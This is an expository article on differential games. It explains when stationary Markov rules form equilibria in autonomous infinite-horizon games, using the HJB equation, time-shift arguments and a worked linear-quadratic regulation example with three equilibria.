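# Stationary and time-dependent Markov equilibria in autonomous differential games

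## Differential games and the rules players can follow

In a differential game, several players act simultaneously on a shared quantity in continuous time, and a differential equation describes how that quantity changes. The early examples were military, such as a missile chasing an aircraft. Economists now use the framework for firms that compete for customers and for countries that emit into one atmosphere. Bressan, in the 2011 tutorial *Noncooperative Differential Games*, credits Isaacs with first developing the theory and presents it as an extension of optimal control, the mathematics of steering one system towards one goal. A single decision-maker can look for the best way to steer, but with two players, the best course for each depends on what the other does and on what each can observe during the game.

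### The state and the payoffs

The state x(t) is the variable that sums up the situation at time t. Player i chooses an action u_i(t) from a set of allowed actions, and the actions of all N players, together with the state itself, determine how fast the state changes:

ẋ(t) = f(x(t), u₁(t), …, u_N(t)), with x(0) = x₀.

Bressan gives an example in which two firms sell the same product and advertise to win each other's customers. Firm 1's market share x changes over time at the rate ẋ = (1 − x)u₁ − xu₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the two firms' advertising spending. Firm 1's advertising works on the customers it does not yet have, a share of 1 − x, and firm 2's advertising works on firm 1's customers. Equal spending leaves x unchanged at x = 0.5 but lowers it at x = 0.8, because firm 2 then has more people left to win over.

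Each player also has a running payoff L_i, the gain (or cost) per unit of time. In the advertising game it is the revenue from the current share minus the cost of the current advertising. The total adds this up over time:

J_i = ∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) L_i(x, u₁, …, u_N) dt + e^(−rT) S_i(x(T)).

The factor e^(−rt) discounts payoffs exponentially at the rate r. With r = 0.05 per year, a payoff ten years away counts for about 61% of the same payoff today. S_i is a final payoff that depends on the state in which the game ends, for instance the value of the customers a firm still has on the last day. The game has a finite horizon if T is a definite date, but if T is infinite, the game never ends and there is no final payoff. In some games, players minimise costs instead of maximising gains.

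### What a player can react to

Bressan stresses that a complete description of the game must also specify what the players can observe. He assumes that every player knows the dynamics, the payoffs, the starting state and the current time. The remaining question is whether they can also see the current state.

A player who cannot observe the state during the game can only follow an open-loop strategy, a plan u_i(t) that gives the action as a function of the date alone. For example, a firm follows such a plan if it sets its monthly advertising budgets for the year in January and never looks at its sales again.

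Players who do see the state can use a Markov rule (also called a feedback rule) φ_i(t, x), which gives the action as a function of the date and the current state. Suppose the firm checks its market share every morning and spends more when the share is low, but for any given share spends less in the last weeks before it withdraws the product. This rule is time-dependent because the same state leads to different actions on different dates. A stationary rule φ_i(x) leaves out the date. For example, the firm might spend two million a month for every ten points of market share its rival holds, whatever the month.

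A player who takes the same action at every date and in every state follows both an open-loop plan and a stationary rule. *A dynamic theory of spatial externalities* (2021) contains such an equilibrium and calls it a trivial stationary Markovian equilibrium. Strategies with memory fall outside these categories, and Buratto lists them separately in the lecture slides *Differential games*. They can depend on the whole past of the state, whereas Markov rules depend on the past only through the current state.

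For a lone decision-maker, a plan and a rule give the same best path. De Frutos, Gatón and Novo (2021), in *On Discrete Approximations to Infinite Horizon Differential Games*, point out that this equivalence fails when several people decide. The advertising game shows why. A firm that changes its market share also changes what its rival will do next if the rival follows a Markov rule, but not if the rival follows an open-loop plan.

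### Two players who regulate one state

One small game will serve as the example throughout. Two players regulate a single state with

ẋ = 2x − u₁ − u₂,

and player i minimises ½∫(x² + u_i²) dt, from now on and without end unless an end date is stated. There is no discounting. The state could be the deviation of a temperature from its target, and it can be positive or negative. If nobody acts, any deviation grows at the rate 2x and doubles about every 0.35 units of time. Effort by either player pushes against it with equal strength.

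Both players want to keep x near zero with little effort. They bear the same cost from the deviation, but each bears the cost of only their own effort. At x = 1, a total effort of 2 holds the state in place. If the players share this effort equally, each bears a cost of 1 per unit of time. If player 2 does everything, player 1's cost falls to 0.5 and player 2's rises to 2.5. Sharing gives a lower total cost (2 against 3), but each player would still rather have the other do the work. They cannot both stop, though, because with no effort from x = 1, each would bear a cost of about 6.7 in the first unit of time, and the cost would grow without limit after that.

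Jaakkola and Wagener (2026), in *Markov-Perfect Equilibria in Differential Games*, study the same temptation among countries that share a climate. Each country would like to free-ride on the others' restraint, and each is harmed by the common carbon stock.

### Best replies and equilibrium

A best reply is the strategy that gives a player the best payoff when all the others' strategies are fixed. Substituting the others' rules into the dynamics reduces finding a best reply to a one-player control problem. Suppose player 2 in the example follows the rule u₂ = 2x. Player 1 then faces ẋ = 2x − u₁ − 2x = −u₁, so the state no longer grows by itself, and player 1's best reply is u₁ = x, half of player 2's control.

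A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. The pair just described is not an equilibrium, because the best reply to u₁ = x is about 2.41x, so player 2 would want to do still more. Bressan gives a complete example using a static game. Two players each pick a number between 0 and 4, a for the first and b for the second, and receive 2a + 2b − a²/2 and a + b − b²/2 respectively. Whatever the other picks, a = 2 is best for the first player and b = 1 for the second, so (2, 1) is the only equilibrium, with payoffs of 4 and 2.5. Both players would do better at (3, 2), with payoffs of 5.5 and 3, but (2, 1) is still an equilibrium because neither can gain by changing their choice alone.

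A profile of Markov rules is a Markov-perfect equilibrium if each rule is a best reply from every date and every state, including states that play never reaches. Suppose two fishing fleets each follow the rule "catch 5% of the stock a year, and stop if it falls below 100 tonnes", and the stock regrows fast enough to stay well above 100. Markov perfection still requires stopping to be a best reply at 90 tonnes. If each fleet would instead rush to catch the last fish, the rules are not a Markov-perfect equilibrium. Rincón-Zapatero (2024), in *What Does a Dynamic Oligopoly Maximize?*, writes this requirement as an inequality that must hold at every date t and state x, so that no player can gain by switching alone to another rule.

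Comparing payoffs requires a path of the state for every combination of rules, but the differential equation may have no ordinary solution if a rule jumps at some state. A common remedy is to admit only combinations that produce a proper path. Jaakkola and Wagener object that what one player may do then depends on what the others choose at the same moment, so the model is no longer a noncooperative game in Nash's sense. The other common remedy is to allow only continuous rules, but this often leaves a player without a best reply, because the natural candidate jumps. For games with a single state variable, Jaakkola and Wagener solve the problem with a broader notion of a solution to the differential equation, under which every combination of rules yields a payoff. The linear rules of the running example raise none of these difficulties.

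### What makes a game autonomous

A game is autonomous when the dynamics f, the running payoffs L_i and the sets of allowed actions do not depend on the date, except that players may discount their payoffs. The state and the actions can change over time, but given actions in a given state must always have the same effect. The regulation example is autonomous because an effort of 1 at x = 3 has the same effect and the same cost on any day. A climate model in which clean technology improves every year, regardless of what the players do, is not autonomous. *An Integral Transformation Approach to Differential Games* (Boucekkine, Fabbri and colleagues, 2025) cites such exogenous technological progress as a non-autonomous feature.

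The discount factor e^(−rt) plainly contains the date, so the exception needs a reason. Take a player who stands at date s and compares two courses of action from there on. Since

e^(−rt) = e^(−rs) · e^(−r(t−s)),

every payoff in the comparison carries the same constant e^(−rs). The rest depends only on the time elapsed since s. Multiplying both totals by one positive number cannot change which is larger. With r = 0.05, a player who prefers 110 a year from now to 100 now will have the same preference between years 20 and 21; the two amounts have merely shrunk in the same proportion. *Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* (2013), which treats games in separate periods with an element of chance, uses this property to explain why stationary rules suit discounted games: two continuations that start from the same state are strategically equivalent.

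The argument needs a constant discount rate. Under a weight such as 1/(1 + t), year 1 counts half as much as year 0, while year 11 counts eleven twelfths as much as year 10, so the ranking of two courses of action can change with the date. The definition also allows a fixed end date. A game that stops at T can have autonomous dynamics and running payoffs, but the time to go, T − t, shrinks as the game proceeds, and players' choices may depend on it.

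Bressan and Nguyen (2016), in *Stability of Feedback Solutions for Infinite Horizon Noncooperative Differential Games*, call it "natural" to look for time-independent rules in infinite-horizon games with dynamics and payoffs of this sort. Whether such rules remain an equilibrium when a rival can use rules that depend on the date requires a separate proof.

### A stationary rule is not a steady state

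Stationarity can be confused with a steady state. A steady state is a value at which the state stops moving along a path, while stationarity describes the rule itself, and either can occur without the other.

If both players in the example use the stationary rule u_i = 2x (an illustration, not an equilibrium), then ẋ = 2x − 4x = −2x and the state shrinks as x₀e^(−2t). The players' actions shrink with it, although their rule never changes. If player 1 instead uses the rule (1 + sin t)x and player 2 uses (1 − sin t)x, both rules depend on the date, and each player's effort rises and falls forever. But the efforts always add up to 2x, so ẋ = 0 and the state stays at its initial value.

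A single stationary rule can move the state towards a steady state from one side and away from it on the other. In some of the climate equilibria that Jaakkola and Wagener construct, emissions depend only on the carbon stock. When the stock is slightly below a low steady state, countries emit heavily and it rises back. When it is slightly above, they emit only a little more than would hold it there, and the stock gradually rises to a higher steady state. Linear games behave more simply. Bressan and Nguyen analyse a discounted game related to the regulation example and show that the equilibrium rules they construct bring the state to a single rest point from any start, provided that the state's own growth rate is at least as large as the discount rate and the cost weights are not too small.

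### The value function and its equation

Checking a best reply requires comparing actions whose consequences come much later. The value function V_i(t, x) allows this comparison by giving the best payoff player i can still obtain from state x at date t, with the others' rules fixed.

Consider a short stretch of time dt. The player collects L_i dt and then has the value of the new state at the new date, reduced by the factor 1 − r dt for discounting. The best action makes this sum as large as possible, and the largest sum is V_i(t, x) itself. Expanding to first order in dt and cancelling gives the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman (HJB) equation:

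rV_i − ∂V_i/∂t = max over u_i of { L_i(x, u_i, φ₋ᵢ(t, x)) + (∂V_i/∂x) · f(x, u_i, φ₋ᵢ(t, x)) }.

Here φ₋ᵢ stands for the rules of everyone except i. V_i is like the price of an asset that pays the dividend L_i. The price changes as the state moves and as time passes, and the dividend plus the price changes must equal the interest rV_i. A finite-horizon game adds the condition V_i(T, x) = S_i(x). When the players minimise costs, "max" becomes "min".

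We can now verify the earlier best reply. With u₂ = 2x, player 1 faces ẋ = −u₁ and no discounting. The candidate V₁ = ½x² does not depend on the date, so the left side is zero. The right side is the minimum over u₁ of ½x² + ½u₁² − xu₁, which is also zero and is reached at u₁ = x.

A problem from Buratto's slides illustrates the role of the time derivative in the HJB equation. One player maximises the integral of x·u up to a date T, with ẋ = u and u between −1 and 1. The best action is to move x away from zero at full speed, and the value is (T − t)²/2 + (T − t)|x|. Both sides of the HJB equation equal (T − t) + |x|. The value depends on the date, although neither the dynamics nor the running payoff does, because less time remains to earn the payoff as t increases. The best action away from zero does not depend on the date. At x = 0, moving up and moving down are equally good, and the value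 has a kink, so its derivative with respect to x does not exist there. Kinks can occur even in problems with smooth data, and mathematicians then use a weaker notion of solution, the viscosity solution.

An endless game has no final date at which to fix the value, so De Frutos and colleagues quote a standard theorem that instead uses a condition on the distant future. The value must be bounded, or at least bounded below and, once discounted, not positive in the limit along the path. Rules that achieve the maximum in every player's equation then form an equilibrium. Each player's equation contains the other players' rules, which come from their own equations. The equations therefore have to be solved together, which causes most of the difficulty of differential games.

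## Why time-independent rules can form an equilibrium

A player whose rival follows a stationary rule can still make its own actions depend on time. For example, a firm could advertise heavily in even years and not at all in odd ones. Two stationary rules form an equilibrium only if neither player can gain by switching to such a time-dependent strategy. In an infinite-horizon autonomous game, neither can, provided that a stationary best reply exists, because the game starting in a given state today is identical to the game starting in that state ten years from now.

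### Resetting the clock

Suppose the game is in state x at date t, and the players follow the rules φ from then on. Valued at date t, player i's payoff is

J_i(t, x; φ) = ∫ₜ^∞ e^(−r(s−t)) L_i(x(s), φ(s, x(s))) ds.

Now count time from date t by writing s = t + τ. The discount factor becomes e^(−rτ) and the integral runs from 0 to infinity. Since the dynamics do not contain the date, the same actions move the state along the same path whether they begin at date t or at date 0. Therefore

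J_i(t, x; φ) = J_i(0, x; φᵗ), where φᵗ(τ, y) = φ(t + τ, y).

The rules φᵗ are the rules φ started t units of time early. If a firm doubles its spending in year 12 under φ, it does so in year 2 under φ¹⁰. Every course of play possible from x at date t corresponds to one from x at date 0, with the same payoff for every player. If the rules are stationary, φᵗ and φ are the same, and the payoff depends only on x. Rincón-Zapatero then drops the date from the description of a starting point.

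Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium I. Observable Actions*, give a version of this idea for games played in separate periods. They treat two histories (full records of past actions) as equivalent if the same actions remain available after both and every player ranks their own continuation strategies in the same way. For games that "look the same" from any period, they also allow histories of different lengths to be equivalent. Constant discounting does not prevent this, since it leaves every ranking unchanged.

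### The best reply to stationary rules

If all of player i's rivals use stationary rules, player i faces the dynamics f(x, u_i, φ₋ᵢ(x)), which contain no date. This is a one-player control problem, and the clock argument applies to it as well. Valued at date t, the best payoff from state x is therefore some function V(x), the same on every date. Valued at date 0, it is e^(−rt) V(x). Since V itself does not change with the date, the term ∂V/∂t in the general HJB equation is zero, which leaves

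rV(x) = max over u_i of { L_i(x, u_i, φ₋ᵢ(x)) + V′(x) · f(x, u_i, φ₋ᵢ(x)) }.

Because nothing in this equation depends on the date, the same actions reach the maximum in a given state on every date. The player can therefore pick one for each state and keep to it.

Delay does not help a firm deciding when to launch a campaign. Suppose the firm can stay at its present market share and earn 5 a year, or launch a campaign that is worth 120 at the moment of launch. At a discount rate of 0.05, staying forever is worth 100. Waiting ten years and then launching is worth 0.39 × 100 + 0.61 × 120, or about 112. Any delay gives a weighted average of staying forever and launching now, so no launch date can beat the better of the two. If staying earned 6 a year, both would be worth 120, and every launch date would be equally good. The firm could then choose its launch date by the calendar and still be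 making a best reply, but a stationary rule would do equally well.

The regulation example allows a direct check. With player 2 following u₂ = 2x, player 1 faces ẋ = −u₁ and has the best reply u₁ = x. For any plan at all,

½(x² + u₁²) = ½(x − u₁)² + x·u₁,

and x·u₁ = −x·ẋ is the rate at which ½x² falls. If the total cost is finite, x must go to zero, and adding up over time gives

J₁ = ½x₀² + ½∫(x − u₁)² dt.

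The second term is the penalty for departing from u₁ = x, and it does not depend explicitly on time. From x₀ = 1, the best reply costs 0.5. If player 1 instead does nothing for one unit of time and then switches to u₁ = x, the state stays at 1 during the wait and the total cost is 1.

In *The Intrinsic Comparative Dynamics of Locally Differentiable Feedback Nash Equilibria*, Caputo and Ling use the HJB equation without a time derivative for autonomous games with an infinite horizon and exponential discounting by each player. They assume that running payoffs are bounded, so that the discounted totals converge, that an equilibrium exists, and that the value functions are smooth. They note that no general sufficient conditions for this smoothness are known, although it holds in some games, such as linear-quadratic ones. For the equation, they rely on the textbook by Dockner, Jørgensen, Van Long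 and Sorger, *Differential Games in Economics and Management Science* (2000).

However, a best reply may not exist. Suppose someone owns a cask of wine whose value starts at 100 and grows at 6% a year. The owner can sell it at any time for its current value and discounts future income at 5% a year. Selling after t years is worth 100e^(0.01t) today, so a later sale is always better, but never selling is worth nothing. Neither a stationary rule ("sell when the value reaches 500") nor a fixed selling date is best. For games with one state variable, Jaakkola and Wagener prove that, under their assumptions, almost every profile of stationary rules has exactly one Markovian best reply.

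### Why deviations that use the date do not pay

Definitions of equilibrium differ in the deviations they consider. Dockner and Wagener (2014), in *Markov perfect Nash equilibria in models with a single capital stock*, define a Markov strategy as a function of the state alone and compare each player's rule only with other such rules. Bressan and Nguyen use a stronger definition, in which each player's rule must solve a control problem over all possible paths of action u_i(t), including those that depend directly on time.

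If no player can gain by switching to another stationary rule, then usually no player can gain by switching to a rule that depends on time or memory either. Let V(x) be the best payoff that player i can get from state x with any strategy, holding the rivals' stationary rules fixed. If some stationary rule achieves V(x) from every state, the player's equilibrium rule must also achieve it, because it does at least as well as every other stationary rule. No strategy that depends on time or memory can then do better, because against stationary rivals any strategy produces some path of actions, and V(x) is the most that any path can yield.

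The argument holds only if the players are allowed to use a stationary rule that achieves V(x). Jaakkola and Wagener call a set of rules strategically complete when it contains a rule for every best course of action. Suppose two firms can each choose only a constant level of advertising, and each has picked the best constant given the other's. A firm that starts with 5% of the market might still gain by spending heavily at first and less later. The date matters only because the firm is not allowed to react to its market share. If it were, it would do just as well by spending more when its share is low.

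In the regulation example, linear rules are enough. If each player uses u_i = kx with k = (2 + √7)/3 ≈ 1.55, the calculation from the previous subsection gives

J₁ = ½k·x₀² + ½∫(u₁ − kx)² dt

for every plan of player 1 that has a finite cost, and the same formula holds for player 2. Neither can gain by any deviation, whether or not it uses the date, so the two rules are an equilibrium.

By the clock argument, when players use stationary rules, a best reply from state x at date 0 is also a best reply from x at date t, so Markov perfection only needs to be checked across states. Caputo and Ling take the exact condition from the same textbook. If a stationary profile is an equilibrium from every state in the state space, it is also subgame perfect, meaning that it remains an equilibrium from any point the game might reach. Dockner and Wagener call equilibria "local" when their rules cover only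 part of the state space. Such rules do not meet the condition in the full game, because they do not specify what the players would do if the state left that part.

### Shifting an equilibrium in time

A player gains nothing by using the date if rivals ignore it. If a rival does use it, the date helps predict what that rival will do next. Maskin and Tirole use the term "bootstrapping" for cases where a player conditions on a variable only because others do. For example, if firm 2 always advertises heavily in even years, firm 1 has a reason to use the date, and its response may give firm 2 a reason to continue. The argument so far does not rule out such an equilibrium, and some infinite-horizon autonomous games have equilibria in time-dependent rules.

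If an equilibrium depends on time, shifting it in time gives other equilibria. Suppose the rules φ are a Markov-perfect equilibrium, and let φˢ(t, x) = φ(t + s, x) be the same rules shifted by s. If a player could gain by deviating from φˢ in state x at date t, the same deviation made s later would be a gain against φ in state x at date t + s. No such gain exists because φ is an equilibrium, so φˢ is an equilibrium too. For example, if two firms have an equilibrium in which they take turns at heavy advertising and swap roles every January, they have another in which they swap every July. Shifting this two-year cycle by two years gives the same rules, whereas the stationary equilibria are those that every shift leaves unchanged.

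A class of rules is closed under time shifts if shifting any profile in the class gives a profile that is also in the class. If such a class contains exactly one Markov-perfect equilibrium, that equilibrium must be stationary, because each of its shifted versions is also an equilibrium in the class and must therefore be the same profile. Linear rules u = h(t)x with bounded gains are closed under shifts, but rules under which a firm stops advertising on 1 January 2030 are not, because a shift moves the stopping date.

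Uniqueness implies stationarity only in an infinite-horizon game. *Asymptotic analysis of linear feedback Nash equilibria in nonzero-sum linear–quadratic differential games* reports that the feedback equilibrium on any fixed finite horizon is unique for all but exceptional parameter values, at least when the state and the controls are scalars. Shifting that equilibrium in time would also shift the end of the game, so the uniqueness argument does not apply, and the equilibrium's gains usually change as the end approaches. The paper also finds that the infinite-horizon version of the game can have several stationary equilibria.

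When there are several equilibria, the shift argument does not imply that any of them is stationary. Similarly, symmetry between players does not imply that every equilibrium is symmetric. Suppose two flatmates must each decide whether to take out the rubbish. Each would rather have the other do it, but would do it alone rather than leave it. The situation is symmetric, yet if neither randomizes, exactly one of them takes out the rubbish in every equilibrium. Swapping their names turns one of these equilibria into the other, much as a shift in time turns one time-dependent equilibrium into another. The flatmates also have a symmetric equilibrium, but in it each takes out the rubbish with a probability strictly between zero and one.

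Maskin and Tirole's existence result also allows players to randomise. They show that a stationary equilibrium exists in stationary games with separate periods and finitely many actions in each period, provided the distant future matters little, which constant discounting ensures. To prove this, they require each player to choose in the same way, possibly at random, whenever the same situation recurs, and they add a small probability of mistakes. They find an equilibrium of this restricted game and then let the probability of mistakes shrink to zero.

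Most differential games fall outside this result because their players choose from a continuous range of actions and their rules usually do not involve chance. *Infinite Horizon Noncooperative Differential Games* (2006) proves that feedback equilibria exist for one class of infinite-horizon games with nonlinear, discounted costs, and gives counterexamples to their uniqueness and stability. No such guarantee is available in general. Bressan and Nguyen note that even with one state variable, the HJB equations have infinitely many solutions in some games and none in others.

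### Reasons to choose a stationary equilibrium

Economists often restrict attention to stationary rules even where other equilibria may exist. Maskin and Tirole defend this choice on the principle that players should behave the same way in two situations where they have the same options and the same preferences over them. This principle rules out the firms that take turns, because nothing in the market distinguishes an even year from an odd one. The restriction is also practical, since it usually leaves fewer equilibria and it reduces the number of parameters to estimate when fitting the model to data.

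Maskin and Tirole also quote an objection to stationarity in bargaining models from the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein. Suppose player 1's stationary strategy is always to demand half of a surplus, but player 1 has in fact demanded 60% for 17 rounds. Player 2 must still expect a demand for half in round 18. Rubinstein concluded that assuming stationarity removes much of what such models are meant to study, which is how beliefs change with experience. Maskin and Tirole reply that the example describes players who are unsure of each other's preferences. In a model with that uncertainty, players' beliefs about each other change in response to each other's actions, even if the strategies are Markovian. The reply is convincing for bargaining, but it does not show that players will coordinate on a stationary equilibrium if a time-dependent one is also available. The principle is a way of selecting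 among equilibria, and a player who expects the rival's strategy to depend on the date would lose by ignoring the date.

### Where the assumptions enter

The clock argument applies only to games without an end date. If the game ends at T, a player at date t has T − t left, so resetting the clock to 0 would lengthen the remaining game. Buratto accordingly lists stationary rules under an infinite horizon. A stationary rule may still be optimal in a game with an end date, as in Buratto's problem with payoff x·u, but the clock argument cannot prove it.

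Without exponential discounting, resetting the clock can change a player's ranking of two plans, as in the earlier example with the weight 1/(1 + t). The players can have different discount rates, as they do in Caputo and Ling, because each player compares only their own payoffs.

The sets of allowed actions must not change with the date either. Suppose a law caps a fishing fleet's annual catch at 100 tonnes this year and lowers the cap by 5 tonnes every year. In ten years the fleet may catch only 50 tonnes, even if the stock is the same, so some courses of play that are possible starting today will not be possible starting then. The maximum in the fleet's HJB equation is then taken over a set that shrinks over time, and the time derivative of the value function reappears in the equation. Limits that depend only on the state cause no such problem. Dockner and Wagener, for example, let the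 available actions vary with the capital stock.

The state must also include everything that affects future payoffs. Suppose a firm's advertising works less well as its brand ages, but the state includes only the firm's market share. The same share then leads to different futures in year 1 and year 9. A value function V(x) cannot capture this difference, so the HJB equation without a time derivative is wrong. A firm following the best rule based on market share alone could do better by also using the date, because it could infer the brand's age from it. Adding the brand's age to the state makes the game autonomous again.

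### Treating the date as a state

Any game can be made autonomous in the same way, by adding a state variable y that starts at 0 and grows at the rate ẏ = 1. Since y always equals the date, it can replace t in the dynamics and the payoffs. The new game has the state (x, y), and a time-dependent rule φ(t, x) in the old game becomes a stationary rule φ(y, x) in the new one. For a game with a fixed end, the extra variable can be the time remaining, which falls at the rate of 1 and ends the game when it reaches zero.

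The substitution does not make the game any easier to solve. With the larger state, the stationary HJB equation becomes

rV = max over u_i of { L_i + (∂V/∂x) · f + ∂V/∂y }.

The last term is the time derivative in different notation, and moving it to the left side gives back the general equation. The extended game also has no steady state, because y never stops growing. Whether a game is autonomous therefore depends on the choice of state, and saying that it has a stationary equilibrium means little until the state is specified.

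There is often a better state variable than the date. In the climate model where clean technology improves every year regardless of what the players do, the carbon stock alone is not a sufficient state. If the technology level a improves by 2% a year, then ȧ = 0.02a, and the game is autonomous in the carbon stock and a. Unlike the date, a has a direct economic meaning, and the resulting rule also specifies the countries' actions at technology levels they would normally reach only later.

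Maskin and Tirole criticise the literature for choosing its state variables in a "largely ad hoc" way, and they derive the state from the game instead. They group histories into as few classes as possible such that, if all the other players distinguish only between classes, each player has the same preferences over continuation strategies after any two histories in the same class. In games where players who move at the same time affect each other's decisions, there is exactly one coarsest grouping, and its classes are the states. One can add the date to the state of an autonomous game, but this procedure removes it, because a player's preferences do not depend on the date when nobody else's behaviour does.

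The procedure keeps only the part of the date that affects the rest of the game. Maskin and Tirole discuss games whose payoffs repeat in a cycle, where a stationary strategy generally depends on the point in the cycle but not on the number of cycles that have passed. In a fishery with a yearly spawning season, for example, the catch may depend on the stock and the month, but not on the year. The rest of the game differs from month to month but is the same from every January, so the game becomes stationary if a whole year counts as one period.

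## Finding stationary equilibria in linear-quadratic games

In most games, nobody can solve the players' stationary HJB equations by hand. The main exception is linear-quadratic games, which have linear dynamics and quadratic costs. When players use linear rules in these games, the HJB equations reduce to algebraic equations. Engwerda (1999), in *The Solution Set of the n-Player Scalar Feedback Nash Algebraic Riccati Equations*, mentions environmental economics and the coordination of macroeconomic policy as fields that use such games. In these models, a linear equation approximates the economy, and each party is penalized for squared deviations from its target. The regulation example is also a linear-quadratic game.

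### From the HJB equation to the Riccati equations

Suppose player 2 uses u₂ = h₂x. If the state starts twice as far from zero and player 1 doubles every action, the whole path doubles and the cost quadruples. Player 1's lowest possible cost must therefore be proportional to x², which justifies the guess V₁ = ½p₁x² with an unknown number p₁. The HJB equation becomes

0 = min over u₁ of { ½x² + ½u₁² + p₁x·(2x − u₁ − h₂x) }.

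The minimum is at u₁ = p₁x, so the best reply is linear and its gain h₁ equals p₁. Substituting u₁ = h₁x leaves x² in every term. Dividing by it gives one equation for player 1, and the same steps for player 2 give another:

h₁² + 2h₁h₂ − 4h₁ − 1 = 0,
h₂² + 2h₁h₂ − 4h₂ − 1 = 0.

These are the algebraic Riccati equations of the game. A single player would solve h² − 4h − 1 = 0 and choose the gain 2 + √5 ≈ 4.236. With two players, the term 2h₁h₂ couples the equations, which allows several solutions.

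The same steps work for N players with the dynamics ẋ = ax + b₁u₁ + … + b_N u_N and the costs ½∫(q_i x² + r_i u_i²) dt. With s_i = b_i²/r_i, the equations are

q_i + s_i p_i² + 2p_i(a − s₁p₁ − … − s_N p_N) = 0, for i = 1, …, N.

The rules are u_i = −(b_i p_i/r_i)x, and player i's cost is ½p_i x₀². The term in brackets is the rate at which the state grows when all players follow these rules. Engwerda reports that if all q_i and r_i are positive, every solution with positive p_i is an equilibrium and brings the state to zero. If the players can use only rules without memory, every equilibrium must also come from such a solution.

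### The three equilibria of the example

Subtracting the second equation of the example from the first gives

(h₁ − h₂)(h₁ + h₂ − 4) = 0,

so either the gains are equal or they add up to 4.

Equal gains must satisfy 3h² − 4h − 1 = 0, which has the roots (2 + √7)/3 ≈ 1.549 and (2 − √7)/3 ≈ −0.215. With the negative root, both players would push the state away from zero, and it would grow at the rate 2.43. The formula ½h·x₀² would also give a negative cost, which is impossible because the running cost is never negative. This leaves h ≈ 1.549, for which the state follows ẋ ≈ (2 − 3.097)x and decays at the rate 1.097.

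If the gains add up to 4, the first equation becomes h₁² − 4h₁ + 1 = 0, with the roots 2 + √3 ≈ 3.732 and 2 − √3 ≈ 0.268. One player uses the larger gain and the other the smaller. Either player can have the larger gain, so this case contains two equilibria. In both, the state decays at the rate 2.

A hand check of the best replies needs one more formula. Against a rival with the constant gain k, player 1 faces ẋ = (2 − k)x − u₁, and the Riccati equation gives the reply

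h = (2 − k) + √((2 − k)² + 1).

The best reply to k = 1.549 is 0.451 + 1.097 = 1.549, so each player's rule is the best reply to the other's. The best reply to k = 3.732 is −1.732 + 2 = 0.268, and the best reply to k = 0.268 is 1.732 + 2 = 3.732, so these rules are also best replies to each other. Completing the square, as before, shows that no other plan does better against a constant k, even one that depends on time.

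| Equilibrium | Gain of player 1 | Gain of player 2 | Decay rate | Cost of player 1 | Cost of player 2 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 1.549 | 1.549 | 1.097 | 0.774 | 0.774 | 1.549 |
| Player 1 works harder | 3.732 | 0.268 | 2 | 1.866 | 0.134 | 2 |
| Player 2 works harder | 0.268 | 3.732 | 2 | 0.134 | 1.866 | 2 |

The costs are for x₀ = 1. In the unequal equilibria, one player does almost as much as a lone regulator would. The other has little reason to help, because the state already falls at the rate 1.732 without them. The hard-working player would prefer to do less, but the rival's gain is so small that the state would grow at the rate 1.732 without the hard-working player's control, and the reply with the lowest cost is a gain of 3.732. Two players who could sign a contract to minimise their total cost would both use the gain 1 + √2 ≈ 2.414, and each would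 have a cost of 0.604. They do not reach this outcome without a contract because the best reply to a gain of 2.414 is only 0.668.

Computing best replies in turn leads to one of the unequal equilibria unless the starting gain is exactly 1.549, the value in the equilibrium with equal gains. Suppose player 2 starts with a gain of 2. Player 1 answers with 1, player 2 with 2.41 and player 1 with 0.67. The next replies are 3.00, 0.42 and 3.46, and the gains converge to 3.732 for player 2 and 0.268 for player 1. This procedure is only a way of computing equilibria and does not predict which one real players would reach. Later sections discuss how a long game with an end date picks out one of the three equilibria in a different way, and how some time-dependent equilibria of the endless game move between them.

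### Counting equilibria by how fast the state decays

Engwerda counts equilibria by treating the decay rate, here called m, as the unknown. Let g_i = s_i p_i, which in the example is simply the gain h_i, and let σ_i = s_i q_i. The number σ_i is large if player i cares a lot about the state or can move it cheaply. The Riccati equations become

g_i² − 2m·g_i + σ_i = 0, with m = g₁ + … + g_N − a.

For a given m, each player has two possible gains, a high one, m + √(m² − σ_i), and a low one, m − √(m² − σ_i). An equilibrium is a choice of high or low for each player, together with a value of m that makes the gains add up to a + m. The square roots are real only if m is at least the square root of the largest σ_i, so the state always decays at least that fast.

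In the example, σ₁ = σ₂ = 1 and a = 2, so the two gains must add up to m + 2. Two low gains add up to 2m − 2√(m² − 1), which is at most m + 1, so they cannot produce an equilibrium. One high and one low gain add up to 2m, which gives m = 2 and the two equilibria with unequal gains. Two high gains add up to 2m + 2√(m² − 1), which gives m = 1.097 and the equilibrium with equal gains. Three of the four ways to assign high and low gains therefore produce an equilibrium.

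With N players there are 2^N ways to assign high and low gains. Engwerda proves that if the uncontrolled state grows fast enough and the σ_i all differ, every assignment except "everyone low" yields exactly one equilibrium, so there are 2^N − 1 in total. Low gains shrink as m rises, so if all players choose them, their efforts cannot offset a fast-growing state. For all other values of a, the number of equilibria lies between 1 and 2^N − 1. There is always at least one because two of the curves relating a to m start from the same point, and one rises without limit while the other falls without limit, so together they pass through every value of a.

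With two players, there can thus be one or three equilibria, as *Asymptotic analysis of linear feedback Nash equilibria in nonzero-sum linear–quadratic differential games* had found. Engwerda (2000), in *Feedback Nash equilibria in the scalar infinite horizon LQ-Game*, worked out which parameters lead to each number. Two equilibria can occur only at borderline parameter values. Engwerda's examples suggest that, in general, an even number occurs only at isolated values of a.

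Adding a third identical regulator to the example gives four equilibria when a = 2. In one, all three players use the gain 1. In each of the others, one player uses 3 and the other two use 1/3. There are seven equilibria at a = 1.9 and at a = 2.1. As a approaches 2 from either side, three of the seven merge with the one in which all gains are equal.

### When the equilibrium is unique

If the state shrinks without any control (a < 0), Engwerda shows that the equilibrium is unique for any number of players, provided that the weights q_i are positive. Nobody then needs a rival's help to avoid an exploding cost. More generally, the equilibrium is unique whenever

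a < √σ₁ − √(σ₁ − σ₂),

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two largest of the σ_i. In the example, the right side is 1. This bound is exact there, because the unequal equilibria exist only if a is greater than 1. In other games the bound can be far too cautious. If player 2 cared only a quarter as much about the deviation (q₂ = 0.25), the bound would fall to 0.13, although the equilibrium would actually remain unique up to a ≈ 1.62.

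Lockwood's (1996) *Uniqueness of Markov-perfect equilibrium in infinite-time affine-quadratic differential-games* had already given sufficient conditions for uniqueness with two players and one state, along with examples that have several equilibria. Its class of games is somewhat wider, since the dynamics can include a constant term.

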